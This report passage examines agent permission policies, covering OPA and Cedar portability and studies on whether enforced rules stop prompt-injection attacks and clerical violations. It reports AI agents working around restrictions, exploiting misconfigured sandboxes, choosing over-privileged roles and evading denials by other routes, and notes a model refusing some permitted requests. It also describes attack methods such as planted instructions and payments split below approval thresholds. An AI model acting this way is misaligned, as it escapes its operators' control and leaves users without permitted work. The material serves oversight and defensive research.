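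Some researchers agree that outsiders should do the checking. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, want the government to require audits by professionals who follow set standards under public oversight. Raji, Xu and colleagues, in *Outsider Oversight*, draw on audits in other fields to argue that third parties need an effective role. Manheim and colleagues also prefer external audits, if credible standards exist. These are proposals, and there is still no evidence that spot checks improve agents' policies. A regulator could test this by randomly choosing half of a group of companies for unannounced inspections, then comparing the two halves' policies and test results a year later.

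## Does a policy keep its meaning when another organisation uses it?

Leon and colleagues could check thousands of P3P policies with a script because every website used the same tokens with the same official meanings. Agent policies have no shared vocabulary. Suppose Northgate gives version 7 of its email policy to Calder, another invented company. Calder's agent sends email through a tool named `dispatch_mail`, which puts hidden recipients in a field named `blind_copy`. No rule in version 7 mentions `dispatch_mail`, so Calder's engine would follow the default and deny every message. Calder would notice that within minutes, but if a policy written differently let every message through, Calder might not notice for months.

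### One engine, many kinds of input

The closest precedent is Open Policy Agent (OPA). Developers at the software company Styra created it so that companies could keep permission rules in one place instead of writing them into each program. In 2018 it joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a part of the Linux Foundation that hosts software for running cloud services. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces Open Policy Agent Graduation* (2021) lists Goldman Sachs, Netflix, Pinterest and T-Mobile among OPA's users when it reached the foundation's highest level of maturity. Of more than 150 organisations in a survey of OPA users, 91% used it at some stage between testing and production, and more than half had at least two uses for it. Because the survey covered OPA's users, it doesn't show how common OPA is elsewhere.

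In 2025 the creators of Open Policy Agent (OPA) and many of their colleagues moved from Styra to Apple, which uses OPA for its own cloud services. The project promised that its licence and governance would stay the same. heise's *Apple acquires developer of the Open Policy Agent* counts 485 contributors to OPA. An insurer with archived OPA policies therefore doesn't depend on one company, whereas it would with Microsoft's toolkit, which had not moved to a foundation when Rubinlake assessed it.

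OPA probably owes much of its success to its generality. It accepts any structured data as input, and rules in its language, Rego, refer to fields in that data by name. Open Policy Agent's *OPA's Full Stack Policy Language* gives two examples. The input for a web service request might contain a user, a method and a path such as `/finance/salary/bob`, while the input for a server login might contain a user, a server number, a role and an environment. Rego attaches no meaning to these names, so the people who write the rules and the people who build the input have to agree on the names and what they mean, which is much easier inside one company.

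Companies distribute their rules in bundles. Open Policy Agent's (OPA's) *Bundles* describes these as compressed archives of rule and data files, with an optional manifest that can record the revision. OPA regularly checks a server for a new bundle and loads it without restarting. If the company requires signatures and a new bundle's signature fails the check, OPA keeps the old bundle and reports the failure.

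Northgate's list of company domains would be a data file, and Calder would have to replace it with its own. The two bundles would then have different hashes even if both companies used an identical rule. But a signed bundle lists a hash for each file, so an auditor could still confirm that the two companies' rules were the same.

| Part of an OPA policy | Shared between organisations? |
|---|---|
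| Engine and language | Yes, apart from changes in Rego's syntax |
| Bundle format and signatures | Yes |
| Outer fields of the decision log | Yes |
| Input recorded inside each log entry | No |
| Names of tools and resources | No |
| Reference data, such as a list of domains | No |
| Rules | Only where both organisations have the same kind of input |

### How a copied prohibition can stop working

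Suppose Northgate had written its rule on hidden recipients as a list of violations, a pattern that OPA's own documentation uses:

```
package mail

default allow := false

allow if count(violation) == 0

violation contains address if {
  some address in input.bcc
  not endswith(address, "@northgate.example")
}
```

Each hidden recipient outside Northgate counts as a violation, and Open Policy Agent (OPA) allows a message with no violations. Calder copies the file and changes the domain to its own, but Calder's input has no field named `bcc`. OPA treats a missing field as "undefined" and does not report an error. The rule finds no addresses and counts no violations, so OPA allows every hidden recipient.

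An auditor could easily miss this fault. The line `default allow := false` looks like the default-deny rule that a regulator might require as a minimum, but it never takes effect at Calder. Reading the policy file alone wouldn't reveal the fault, which is a mismatch between the file and Calder's input. Sending one forbidden message through the system would expose it.

### Do organisations reuse public rules unchanged?

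A rule is easier to share when another program has already fixed the format of its input. *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foalem, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) includes a Rego rule for Terraform, a program that sets up cloud servers. The rule flags any Amazon server without a label named `Env`. Terraform describes servers in the same way for every customer, so another organisation can use most of the rule unchanged, but each organisation chooses its own label names. A company that uses `Environment` instead would find all its servers flagged, so the mismatch would be hard to miss. The printed rule also uses Rego's older syntax, which current versions of OPA reject unless the bundle or a setting marks it as old.

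Foalem and colleagues studied 399 public software projects that use at least one of nine policy tools. OPA accounted for 62% of the policy files and appeared in 29% of the projects. About 85% of the projects used only one tool. Some of the projects are libraries meant for reuse, such as a collection of Rego rules from Kubescape, a security scanner. But 37% of the sample was documentation, tutorials and demonstrations, and only seven projects involved AI or machine learning.

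These counts show that the tools are common, but not how many organisations run somebody else's rule without editing it. No published figure for that seems to exist. A good start would be to have a script search the study's 12,152 policy files for identical rules in unrelated projects. The search would miss private code, where most companies presumably keep the rules that matter to them.

Foalem and colleagues suggest shared policy libraries as one way to make different tools work together. A library for agents would first need a common description, similar to the one Terraform uses for servers. Without it, each user would have to adapt every rule and test whether it still worked.

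### What Cedar can prove about a policy

Cedar, which AWS developed, is narrower than Rego and has no general loops. Each rule permits or forbids requests, and can specify who is acting, the action, the resource and the conditions. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits.

These limits let software prove what a set of rules permits. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, note that this would be difficult for Rego, because it is based on Datalog, and no program can determine for every pair of Datalog programs whether they are equivalent. For Cedar, they describe a translation into formulas for which a solver can always find the answer. (A solver is a program that searches for values that make a formula true.)

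AWS uses such proofs in AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of an agent that grants discounts on bulk orders. The old rule allows a discount on 50 or more units unless the order includes a limited edition. The new rule refuses limited editions only above 200 units:

```
q = number of units in the order
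L = the order includes a limited edition

old rule allows:  q ≥ 50 and not L
new rule allows:  q ≥ 50 and not (L and q > 200)
```

In simplified form, the comparison has three steps:

1. Software translates both rules into formulas like those above.
2. The solver looks for an order that the new rule allows and the old one denies. Such an order must include a limited edition and have between 50 and 200 units. An order for 73 units fits.
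3. The solver looks for an order that the old rule allows and the new one denies. The old rule allows only orders without a limited edition, and the new rule allows all of those too. No such order exists.

The change therefore adds permissions and removes none. A reviewer comparing the two texts might well conclude the opposite, because the new version has an extra condition. Ordinary tests could find the order for 73 units but could not prove the third step, because it covers every possible order. In Cutler and colleagues' experiments, translating and solving took about 75 milliseconds on average.

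Cedar lets groups contain other groups, so the translation must rule out groups that contain themselves. Stating this condition for every conceivable group could leave the solver without an answer. Cutler and colleagues observed that any policy refers to only a finite number of people, groups and resources, so it is enough to state the condition for those, which guarantees an answer.

AgentCore also partly solves Calder's problem. It uses the tools' own descriptions to generate a schema, here a formal list of the tools and their inputs. When it drafts rules from plain English, it checks them against this schema. At Calder, a rule that referred to `bcc` would fail this check. The check matters because Cedar can also fail silently. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), if a rule causes an error while the engine is deciding a request, the engine ignores that rule. If the ignored rule is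 a prohibition, another rule may allow the action.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof holds only for the schema it assumes. Cutler and colleagues show this with rules for a service that stores software. One rule allows two listed actions, and an engineer replaces it with two rules that allow one action each. The solver confirms that both versions allow the same requests. Then the researchers add an action to the schema as a subtype of "write". The original rule covers subtypes and the replacements don't, so the two versions now differ, although nobody has edited either. Northgate's proof could fail at Calder for the same reason, so Calder would need to rerun it with its own schema.

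The solver also cannot check whether a rule matches what its author intended. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the requirement that refunds be "$500 or less", but its sample rule allows only amounts below 500, so it denies a refund of exactly $500. A check for contradictions would miss this error because the rule is consistent and permits some refunds.

The sample rule also names a particular gateway in a particular region and account. According to AWS's *Policy Integration Examples*, an AgentCore action name combines the deployer's label for a group of tools with the tool's own name, as in `RefundTarget___process_refund`. In Strands Agents, another agent framework that supports Cedar, the action is just the tool's name, such as `search`, and the resource is always `agent`, as Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies* shows. A company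 moving a rule from AgentCore to Strands would have to rewrite those parts even though both use Cedar.

The language is changing too. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that rules in AgentCore can now depend on what an agent did earlier in the session, but only if the company writes them in Dogwood, AWS's open-source extension of Cedar. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* says that every Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. The reverse isn't true, so a rule that would protect Ana's minutes by checking which files the agent had read could not move to an ordinary Cedar engine. Cutler and colleagues' proofs also cover only Cedar, so rules about an agent's history would need new proofs.

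### XACML and AuthZEN

XACML, from the standards body OASIS, was an earlier attempt at a portable policy language. Version 3.0, from 2013, can express detailed permissions and prohibitions, and in principle one organisation could write a policy that another organisation's engine would run.

XACML's use stayed limited, though there is little systematic evidence on why. Cutler and colleagues say that its XML notation can be hard to read, and they found no validator that checks a policy against a schema. Earlier researchers built tools to analyse XACML, but these covered only parts of the language. A more basic obstacle was probably that XACML let each organisation choose most names, so a file moved from one organisation to another still needed editing. None of the nine tools in Foalem and colleagues' study is an XACML engine. This is weak evidence of limited use, because they searched for "policy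 as code", a newer phrase that an XACML vendor might not use.

The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN is less ambitious. Its standard request to an engine consists of a subject, an action, a resource and an optional context. Northgate could therefore replace one engine with another without changing its enforcement point, if both supported AuthZEN.

AuthZEN does not cover the rules, so Northgate would still have to translate them for the new engine. It also lets users choose their own names for ordinary business actions. Northgate would put `send_email` in the action field and Calder would put `dispatch_mail`, and both requests would be valid. AuthZEN is useful to engineers, but an insurer comparing the two companies would gain little from it.

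### Why agents make the naming problem harder

A command line is the hardest tool to describe. An agent with access to `bash`, a common command-line program, can list the files in a folder, delete a database or send an email, all through one tool. A rule that refers only to the tool's name has to treat these actions alike. A rule that checks the text of each command can tell simple cases apart, but the agent could put the same commands in a script with a harmless name and run that instead.

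The consequences also depend on where the command runs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, notes that OpenAI offers an isolated environment for its agents, while Anthropic leaves the isolation of its command-line tool to the customer. Two suppliers could hand over the same line, `allow bash`, even though one agent is confined to a temporary copy of a few files and the other can reach the company's live database.

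Ansari's survey covers four large vendors, each with its own way of controlling what agents do:

| Vendor | Mechanisms that Ansari lists |
|---|---|
| AWS | "Action groups" that define an agent's tools and their inputs |
| Anthropic | Checks on the form of a tool's inputs, confirmation steps when an agent operates a computer, and files called Agent Skills |
| OpenAI | Checks on the form of inputs and outputs, and rules for handing work from one agent to another |
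| Google | Checks on the form of inputs, quotas on running code, and a signature that must accompany certain tool calls |

The entry for AWS doesn't mention AgentCore's Cedar policies, so AWS alone has at least two mechanisms. Ansari rates this kind of control as "currently deployable" because all four vendors already sell it, but a regulator that required every supplier to have permission controls could still receive four sets of files that no single program could compare. The main thing the vendors share is a way of describing the form of a tool's inputs. A developer can use it to require that an email have a recipient, but that requirement doesn't settle whether Lee may be the recipient.

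At least two unrelated new drafts are called "Agent Policy", so a procurement officer who asked for "an Agent Policy file" could receive either. One is a rule language with software for Python, TypeScript and Go, though its developers have not yet published that software in the usual package registries. Its sample policy blocks `bash` entirely when an agent works in the background. The other, limecloud's *Specification*, standardises the record of each decision and explicitly leaves the rule language to others.

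The formats also combine rules differently, which matters even if everyone uses the same names. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a checking system with another set of defaults.

| Format or system | If two matching rules disagree | If no rule matches |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | The prohibition wins | Deny |
| Rego | The policy's author decides | The policy's author decides |
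| Agent Policy, the rule language | The rule with the lower priority number wins | The file's default applies, which in the sample is to ask a person |
| VeriWeave Govern | Deny beats review, and review beats allow | Send to a person for review |

Suppose an Agent Policy file has a rule with priority 10 that lets an agent view files, and a rule with priority 20 that blocks all tools when the agent works in the background. An agent working in the background can still view a file, because the first rule wins. If an engineer translated the two rules into Cedar one by one, the prohibition would win and the agent could not view the file, even though both engines were working correctly.

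### A shared list of actions

VeriWeave Govern shows what a common vocabulary might look like. The system converts each action into fixed fields before checking it, including its type, its purpose, the sensitivity of the data and whether anything leaves the organisation. OPA or Cedar can then evaluate some of the rules. Northgate's `send_email` and Calder's `dispatch_mail` could both become "external message", so one rule could cover both.

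Such a list would have to describe effects, such as paying money or deleting records, because tool names are arbitrary. It could give each effect a common identifier, as the US government format OSCAL does for security controls. The entries would also need the right level of detail. The risk categories in limecloud's draft include `tool_call`, `network` and `credential_use`, but a message to Ana and a message to Lee would both fall under `tool_call`.

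The conversion can introduce new mistakes. If Calder labels `dispatch_mail` as internal messaging, the shared rule will let every message out, even though the rule itself looks correct. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues report no wrongly allowed actions in 60,000 synthetic cases, but those cases apparently reached the system in structured form, so the result provides little evidence about labelling errors. An auditor would need to inspect and test each supplier's table of labels. A command line would need almost every label on the list, so it would make more sense to restrict the files and network connections it can reach.

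### An experiment that would settle much of this

Cutler and colleagues came close to testing this when they compared the speed of Cedar, Rego and OpenFGA, another open-source authorisation system. They ran three example applications in each. Two of the examples came from OpenFGA, and the researchers rewrote them in Cedar and Rego. They wrote the third themselves in all three languages. They generated 100,000 random requests for each measurement and confirmed that all three engines gave the same answers. This is good evidence that a policy can keep its meaning across very different engines, and better evidence than Microsoft's tests across programming languages, which all run the same core program.

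But the same team did all the translating and built the input for all three engines. They also simplified one example for Cedar by allowing each software repository only one owner, where OpenFGA allows several. Companies exchanging policies would not have a common team to settle such differences.

A fair test for agents would start with one policy and a few hundred proposed actions, each with an agreed correct verdict. The actions should include an email with Lee as a hidden recipient, a calendar invitation with the minutes in its notes, and an email sent from a command line. At least three suppliers with independently built systems would load the policy, and engineers who had no part in writing it would connect it to their own tools. They would run it first unchanged, then again after adopting a shared list of actions.

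The organisers should count wrongly allowed and wrongly denied actions separately, since wrongly allowed actions are more dangerous and harder to notice. They should also record how many lines each supplier had to change and how long that took. If the unchanged policy gave the right verdicts everywhere, regulators could reasonably standardise the policy file now. If it worked only with the shared list, they should standardise the list first. If the suppliers' systems still gave different verdicts with the list, a policy file would be evidence only about the system it came from.

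## Do enforced policies stop harmful actions by agents?

An outsider can still learn something about a supplier from a policy that works only in that supplier's system, provided that enforcing the policy prevents harm. Researchers usually test this with simulated attacks. They give an agent an ordinary task, plant an instruction in something it will read, and count how often it does what the attacker wanted. They also count how often it finishes the user's task, because a policy that blocked every call would stop the attacks but also keep the agent from doing its work.

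### Progent and AgentSpec

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses a language model to write a separate policy for each task. If a user asks the agent to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account, the policy would let the agent read email and post to that account, but not send email. A planted instruction to forward the inbox would therefore fail. As the agent gets more information about the task, the model proposes changes to the policy. A solver, like the one AWS uses for Cedar, checks whether each change adds permissions. Changes that only remove permissions take effect immediately, and the rest need approval.

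The main test of Progent used AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with planted attacks. GPT-4o ran the agent and also wrote the policies. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% with no defence to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, software approved every added permission to imitate a careless user. When Shi and colleagues assumed a careful reviewer instead, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes on AgentDojo needed the reviewer's approval.

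Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) wrote the rules in *AgentSpec* by hand. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. One stops a household robot from pouring liquid onto anything except listed safe objects, such as houseplants. Without rules, the agent controlling the robot carried out up to 78.57% of the hazardous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it carried out none. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, which seems acceptable given the hazardous actions prevented.

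The researchers also tested an agent that writes and runs code, using 25 kinds of risky instruction. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run, and most of the others did not contain the fault the instruction had asked for. In this test, though, flagged programs went to a person for inspection. The researchers inspected them carefully themselves, but a developer with a deadline might not be as careful.

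### Newer models and repeat tests

*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) tested GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4 on 949 attacked AgentDojo cases, using one policy for each of AgentDojo's four areas, written and frozen before the test. When AgentCap approves a call, it issues a short-lived, signed permit that covers only that kind of action. It also tracks where important details came from, and blocks a payment if the recipient appears only in text that the policy marks as untrusted, such as a note inside a transaction record. With this check in place, no attack on GPT-5.4 succeeded.

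Some attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded with a policy enforced. Several aimed only to make the model give a misleading answer, which involves no tool call, so no check on tool calls could have stopped them. Others used an argument or a data field that the policy writers had overlooked.

Two teams with rival systems have rerun Progent, so they had some interest in a poor result. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran Progent on the banking tasks with Gemma 4 26B, a small open-weight model. Their system, also called NOMOS, uses a model to translate a written policy into fixed rules once, before the agent starts work.

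| Test on AgentDojo | Agent's model | Who wrote the rules | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, original test | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, for each task | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| Progent, rerun on banking | Gemma 4 26B | The same model, for each task | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
| NOMOS, banking | Gemma 4 26B | The same model, once | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
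| AgentCap | GPT-4o | Researchers | 45.6% → 5.1% | Down 3.1 points |
| AgentCap | GPT-5.4 | Researchers | 33.2% → 0.0% | Down 7.2 points |

Progent's protection largely held up in the banking rerun, but it reduced task completion far more than in the original test. Suresh and Gao found the same kind of loss with GPT-4o. Under attack, their agent completed 73.6% of its tasks with no defence and 59.6% with Progent. The loss often occurred because the generated policy allowed only values expected in advance. The banking suite has 16 tasks, so the difference between Progent and NOMOS in the last column could be due to chance.

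The attacks that got past Progent show a weakness of policies written for a single task. If a user asks the agent to "pay the bill, like last month", the request doesn't name an account, so a policy derived from it can't limit the recipient, and a payment to the attacker's account is allowed. NOMOS had a standing rule that the agent may pay only accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history. The rule blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. The rule gave no way to tell this bill from a forged one, so the agent could not have paid it safely without asking somebody.

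The most recent models resist many attacks without extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. In auto mode, a second model checks each tool call made by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and blocks those that look dangerous. None of the 720 attempts against each of three current Claude models succeeded in this mode. But without extra safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. For GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, an automatic reviewer cut the rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. An outside check therefore made a large difference in Codex but almost none in Claude Code. The testers had tuned their attacks against an older Claude model, so attacks tuned against the newer ones might succeed more often.

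### Violations without an attacker

Northgate's agent may also break a rule by mistake. Yu and colleagues tested this with simulated airline customers and an agent that had the airline's policy in its prompt. Of the calls that changed a booking or other record, 66.3% broke at least one clause. Many of these calls lacked a confirmation, and a more lenient reading of the confirmation clause lowers the figure to 36.8%. With fixed rules outside the model, the rate fell to 2.6%, and the agent completed tasks more reliably over repeated attempts. In a simulated shop, the violation rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

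*LEANGUARD* (2026) breaks down the calls that another such guard stopped. The largest group, 572 calls, lacked authorisation. In 338 cases the agent was about to change something without the customer's confirmation, and in 268 it was acting on something that belonged to somebody else, with some calls having both faults. These are ordinary clerical errors, and a rule can catch them without anyone predicting an attack.

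A newer model makes fewer forbidden calls. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) sent Claude Sonnet 5 requests designed to make it break a policy, for example by transferring more than a set limit. It made a forbidden call in more than 98% of these episodes when it had not seen the policy, and in 13% to 15% when the policy was in its prompt. With the policy in its prompt, it also refused about 9% of permitted requests.

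Shang and colleagues then trained a separate model as a guard, which let violations through in about 8% of episodes. They kept only test cases where ordinary code could determine whether the agent had violated the policy, so rules written in code would presumably have done better. The guard is meant for companies that have a written policy but nobody to turn it into code.

### Warnings, written rules and blocking

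A system can detect a violation and still let it happen. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) kept the same detector and changed only whether its warnings were meant to stop the agent. Attacks succeeded 48.3% of the time with warnings alone and 10.8% of the time when warnings were meant to stop the agent. The remaining successes all came from runs with open-weight models in which the warning never led to a halt. Auditors therefore have good reason to check the mode in a TRACE record.

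Written rules can still help agents that read them. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) found that a single Claude model's safety training does not automatically carry over to a team of agents built on it, partly because responsibility is spread across the team. Making one agent the safety lead and giving the team a shared safety specification restored the single agent's standard of behaviour. The study covered only Claude models. The specification seems to have worked by guiding the agents, so the result supports using clear rules but doesn't show that a gate is necessary.

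Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tried to compare written rules directly with an enforced gate. Four coding agents worked with a one-page rules file, and the gate blocked forbidden requests. A script error left the gate on in every run at three of the four boundaries, so Dhuri could not tell whether the file changed anything there. When two of the written rules clashed, three agents followed the task and one followed the rule.

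### Who wrote the rules

Most of the best results come from rules written with knowledge of the test. Wang and colleagues worked from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks. Suresh and Gao had read the users' tasks, though they did not tailor rules to particular attacks. A compliance officer at Northgate would not have such risk descriptions or tasks to work from.

Wang and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o1, now an old model, to write AgentSpec rules from a few examples. The rules caught 87.26% of risky programs. For the robot, 95.56% of the plans they blocked were hazardous, but they blocked only 70.96% of all hazardous plans. In a driving simulator, they prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, while hand-written rules prevented them in all eight. One of o1's rules banned all pouring, which would also block harmless tasks such as watering houseplants.

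Yu and colleagues ran such drafts through checks that used no language model. The checks repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for the airline and 13% of those for the shop because the rules could not work as written. For instance, the model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools needed to authenticate the user. A much larger model made some of the same kinds of mistakes.

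Experts also make mistakes when writing policies. In AgentCap's customer-service policy, the permission to delete a customer could never take effect, because one rule required something that another ruled out. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) states that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that writing them by hand is error-prone.

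None of these experiments used policies written by compliance staff. The closest is a small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026). Sixteen people who use agents stated their own limits in plain English, such as never sending a tax form to others, and software applied those limits while a real agent worked. Participants tended to either forbid one thing or permit only one thing, and both patterns would fit easily into a rule like Northgate's.

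### Needless reviews and delay

VeriWeave Govern wrongly allowed no actions in 60,000 synthetic cases. Its developers wrote both the rules and the correct answers, so this result mainly shows that the software does what they intended. When they switched off the check for required evidence, such as an approved change ticket, the software wrongly allowed 28.7% of cases.

A smaller test by Mohsenzadegan and colleagues is more informative. They wrote 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law, and two people independently decided whether each action should be allowed, reviewed or denied. The two agreed every time, which suggests that the cases were fairly clear. VeriWeave again allowed nothing wrongly, but it sent 30 of the 80 actions that the two people would have allowed for human review.

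Open Policy Agent and Cedar, running equivalent policies, also made 30 needless referrals, so the cause was probably the policy rather than the engine. Gemma 4 31B, a language model given the same facts, wrongly sent only four cases to review, three of which it should have denied. This fairly small model performed better on these cases than the researchers' own rules, but its answers may not be repeatable, and the test did not include a live agent.

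Checking actions against fixed rules adds little delay. AgentCap's checks took less than 0.2 milliseconds and AgentSpec's took about 1 to 3 milliseconds, while an agent in the AgentSpec tests ran for 10 to 25 seconds. VeriWeave's whole service answered in about 10 milliseconds, and Joshi and colleagues measured roughly the same upper limit for deontic policies. Using a model as the checker takes longer, and a human reviewer takes longer still. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt a design in which a model reads the whole conversation before each change, their simulations took 74% longer.

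### What people do with permission requests

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval, so they object when paying attention.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so real developers may be more careful. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its product. Even so, the gap between the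 testers and auto mode is so wide that it would be unwise to count a person's approval as strong evidence of safety.

Independent studies have similar findings. In *Options, Not Clicks*, 3 of the 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, says repeated approval may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure rather than growing trust. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that as reviewers of agent-written code gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and they asked for changes half as often. Some of this change may be justified if the agents' code improved.

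*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request did not make clear what would happen. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

Even careful reviewers would not stop every harmful action, because they see only what the policy escalates. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested an attack that split a large payment into small ones, each below the level that needed approval. The attack succeeded every time until the researchers added a limit on the total, which blocked it in every case.

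### An illustration of approval load

Suppose Northgate's agents make 2,000 tool calls a day and the policy escalates 3% of them:

2,000 × 0.03 = 60 human decisions a day

One employee could handle all 60 in two hours, at two minutes each. If one of them were dangerous and the employee did no better than Anthropic's testers, the dangerous one would get through about six times in seven.

If the policy also sent a fifth of all calls to review needlessly, as VeriWeave's did with its 150 scenarios, Northgate would have another 400 decisions a day and need about two full-time reviewers. Everyday calls are probably simpler than those scenarios, so the real number should be lower. Northgate could raise its thresholds to reduce the load, but *Approve What, Exactly?* cautions that fewer requests help only if those left are the ones that matter.

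An insurer could use the log to judge how carefully people review requests, by checking the number of escalations per reviewer, the approval rate and the typical time taken. For example, a reviewer who approves 460 requests a day and spends four seconds on each is not actually reviewing them.

### How broad real permissions are

Real permission files are often much looser than the ones in experiments. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a permission request. 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same thing. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

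An auditor could easily misjudge such a file. The line `Bash(python:*)` looks like a narrow permission for one program, but a Python program can delete files, send email or contact any server. Weichselbaum and colleagues found the same weakness in websites' lists of approved domains. Claude Code suspends rules this broad in auto mode, a sensible default that other frameworks could copy.

Counting permissions across suppliers is harder. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined 10,008 public repositories with configuration files for coding agents. Its search for permission settings produced only 31 genuine matches, partly because the formats have no standard way to write these settings.

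Nobody seems to have measured how much of their access deployed agents use. The closest figures are for other software. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) found that the developers of 789 cloud applications had granted an average of 683 permissions per application when 2.4 were needed. A few extreme cases inflate that average, but the typical application still had nine permissions and needed one. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's finding that identities in cloud systems used 1% of their permissions.

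Agents often inherit access set up for people or older software, so they probably have the same unnecessary access. They may also be more likely to use it. The same paper cites a test in which 6 of 11 agents, in over 30% of cases, chose a tool with more privileges than the task needed. An employee with unnecessary access to the payroll may never open it, but an agent might if that were the quickest way to an answer.

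### Would a policy have changed the incidents of 2026?

Anthropic describes three actions by Claude that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, Claude tried to publish a report on a public site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In another, it was about to shut down processes on roughly 2,000 parts of a computing cluster. In the third, it had to set up read-only access to billing and chose a role with full administrative control.

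Fixed rules could have stopped all three, with a list of permitted destinations, a limit on how many processes one command may end, and a ban on granting administrator roles. But someone would have had to think of each rule in advance. The destination list is an obvious precaution, but the process limit is much less obvious.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had taken actions it should not have taken on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In two of the four kinds of case Anthropic lists, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

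A permission policy would probably have prevented some of these harmful actions. In one group of cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form. A rule requiring approval before an agent submits anything to an outside site could have stopped this. In another group, Claude got around a limit in one of its own tools. Software already enforced that limit but did not block every way to get the same result. A stricter policy would allow connections only to approved sites, but it would also prevent any task that needs the open web. Anthropic responded with an extreme version of this restriction on connections.

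After a denial, an agent usually tries something else, which may be a legitimate alternative or a way around the rule. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, watched the agent carry on by another method, and could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit. Auto mode hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. An auditor reading a decision log could also look for a run of denials, followed by an "allow" for an action with a similar effect.

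A policy file can perfectly describe an agent's intended sandbox, the closed environment it is supposed to stay in, and still fail to contain the agent because the sandbox is misconfigured. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of recent internal tests that found several such misconfigured sandboxes. Models had made use of the errors, though none of these cases led to a breach of outside systems. Anthropic has since added a check that blocks a suspected escape before the tool call runs and alerts a person.

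Anthropic also studied harm in everyday use by having a model grade Claude Code sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may do different work, so auto mode's check may not account for the whole difference.

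### From benchmarks to whole deployments

Every attacked benchmark run includes an attempt to mislead the agent. Northgate might face one such attempt a day or one a year, and nobody has published a reliable rate. A fall from 45.6% to 5.1% therefore can't be converted into the number of incidents prevented, which an insurer would want to know.

The experiments also assume much of what an outsider would need to check. Suresh and Gao assume that no call can bypass AgentCap and that the policy labels its sources correctly. Palumbo and colleagues set essentially the same two conditions for their own guarantee. A result of zero successful attacks holds only where both conditions are met, and the experiment provides no evidence that a particular company meets them.

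Tests would be more useful to auditors if the results didn't depend on whether the agent falls for an attack. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's work, as if the attacker already controlled the model. Northgate's inspector could do the same with the email to Lee. The result would then reflect only the enforcement and would stay valid if Northgate changed its model.

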